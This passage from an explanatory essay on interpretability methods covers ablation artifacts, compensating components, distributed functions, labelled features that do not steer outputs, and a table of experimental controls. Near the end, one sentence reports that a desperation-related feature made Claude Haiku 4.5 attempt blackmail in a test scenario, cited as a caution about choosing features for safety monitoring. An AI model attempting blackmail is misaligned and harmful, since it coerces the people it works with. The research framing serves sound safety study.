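| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the average difference between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input makes the network answer "A", as a researcher would hope, but the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The addition also makes the input's fourth value −0.5, although that value is always 0 or 1 in the natural examples.

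A combination of numbers can be unnatural even when each number is within its usual range. For example, the average of the two class A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All four numbers are within range, but the network gives this input a sum of zero and does not recognize it as class A. For a cueing experiment in a language model, it would therefore be safer to copy a group's activations from one real text than to average them over many texts.

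Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention all moved activations away from their natural distribution. They also point to experiments that multiplied features by up to 15. Such changes can be harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. The clearest warning sign is a neuron that activates under the intervention but not on any comparable natural text. Stimulating neurons with pulses of light raises a similar problem in animals, although Jou and colleagues found that the network's own patterns largely persisted.

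Setting a neuron to zero can also give it an unnatural value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about truth. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement takes it below its value on the false one, so the model receives strong evidence for the wrong answer instead of no evidence. On the false statement, setting it to zero strengthens the evidence for the right answer. Averaging the two effects could make an important neuron look unimportant.

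### Working parts that look dispensable

The simplest false negative involves only two neurons. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, neurons A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. When the input is 1, removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so both look useless. A test of sufficiency would accept A alone, B alone or the pair, and preferring the smallest group still leaves a choice between A and B.

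Driving the neurons shows that both have a working route to the output, because setting either one to 1 when the input is 0 turns the output on. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks with a similar property, in which two or more parts carry a decision. Replacing the activity of any one part flips the decision, but removing any one from the weights does not. Nothing in these networks compensates for the removed part, so a harmless ablation is not evidence of a repair mechanism.

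In trained models, other parts often seem to compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. Removing the three main heads together with those backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues treat the backups as inactive until the main heads are removed.

Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that the compensating parts were already counteracting the removed part before its removal. Suppose a group adds 5 to the model's preference for the right answer, and a later neuron responds to the group by subtracting 2, for a net effect of 3. Removing the group also removes the subtraction, so the preference falls by 3 rather than 5, and the later neuron appears to have repaired part of the damage.

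Weakening the group gradually can distinguish the two explanations. A dormant backup should do little until the loss is large, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the loss. Ahmad and colleagues found proportional changes in 68 of the 81 directions they tested, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three intervention strengths also predicted the results at other strengths fairly well. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach behaved this way. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but most of them come from a single task with true and false statements.

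Holding later components at their original outputs while removing the group works as a control under either explanation. In the example, the preference would then fall by the full 5, which is the group's own contribution. The smaller fall of 3 is what the model loses without the group when later components can change.

A function can also be spread across so many neurons that removing any small group has little effect. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the log odds of the right word. Removing ten of them lowers its probability from 99.995% to 99.988%, but removing all 100 lowers it to 50%. Every group of ten would fail the test of necessity, even though the 100 neurons together determine the answer.

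Something similar happens in MambaVision. Its Mamba blocks, one of its two block types, adjust their calculations to each image. Preventing this in one block did at most 0.23 percentage points of damage, but preventing it in all of them removed 20–32% of what the Mamba blocks contribute. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Shuffled changes of the same size, applied to the same blocks at once, compounded much less. Kousar and Zia could therefore show a joint effect that single ablations had missed. Researchers could likewise remove increasingly large sets of neurons from a group and compare the damage at each size with the damage from removing matched sets.

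### Active features that do not steer

A group can be active, have a sensible label and still have no effect on the answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to text about green and promoted words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

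The two features had different effects because they influenced different later features. The effective one was connected to features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green", while the ineffective one was connected to features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

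The hex feature could therefore mislead a researcher in two ways. Its activity and label could lead them to conclude wrongly that it helps to answer the question about grass. Ablating it on that question could lead them to conclude wrongly that it has no effect on any prompt. In Buzsáki's terms, the feature had no effective reader on the grass question but had one on the other prompt.

Downstream connections help to predict which features matter, but only modestly. The researchers assembled ten sets of three to five similar features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each set and scored the rankings from 0 (the steering feature always came first) to 1 (it always came last), so guessing would average 0.5.

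| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Ten sets are very few, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. But even the best score is far from 0, so such descriptions cannot replace an intervention. The mistake could matter in safety work. Among several features related to desperation, the researchers found only one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a test scenario. Someone who chose a feature to monitor by its label might easily have picked a different one.

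### Which control protects which claim?

Each control protects some of the four claims about a real group (co-activation, recurrence, a joint effect and specificity) and leaves the others open.

| Control | Error it exposes | Claim it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the network | Structure that comes from the input or the design of the network | Co-activation and recurrence, as results of training |
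| Permuted weights | Structure that comes from the sizes of the weights | Co-activation and recurrence, as results of training |
| Fresh data | Lucky finds among many candidates | Recurrence |
| Groups matched for size, layer, activity and output norm | Damage that any similar group would cause | Joint effect |
| Natural activation levels | Effects through pathways the model does not normally use | Joint effect and specificity |
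| Later components held at their original outputs | Compensation that hides a group's contribution | Joint effect |
| Prompts that need many other functions | General parts that look specialized, and features whose readers are active elsewhere | Specificity |

If researchers choose control groups whose removal damages a prediction as much as removing the real group does, they cannot use that damage to show that the real group is special. Gong and colleagues could match their sets for damage because they were measuring which backups each removal revealed, not the damage itself. In an ablation study, researchers should match groups on properties they can measure before the ablation and let the damage differ.
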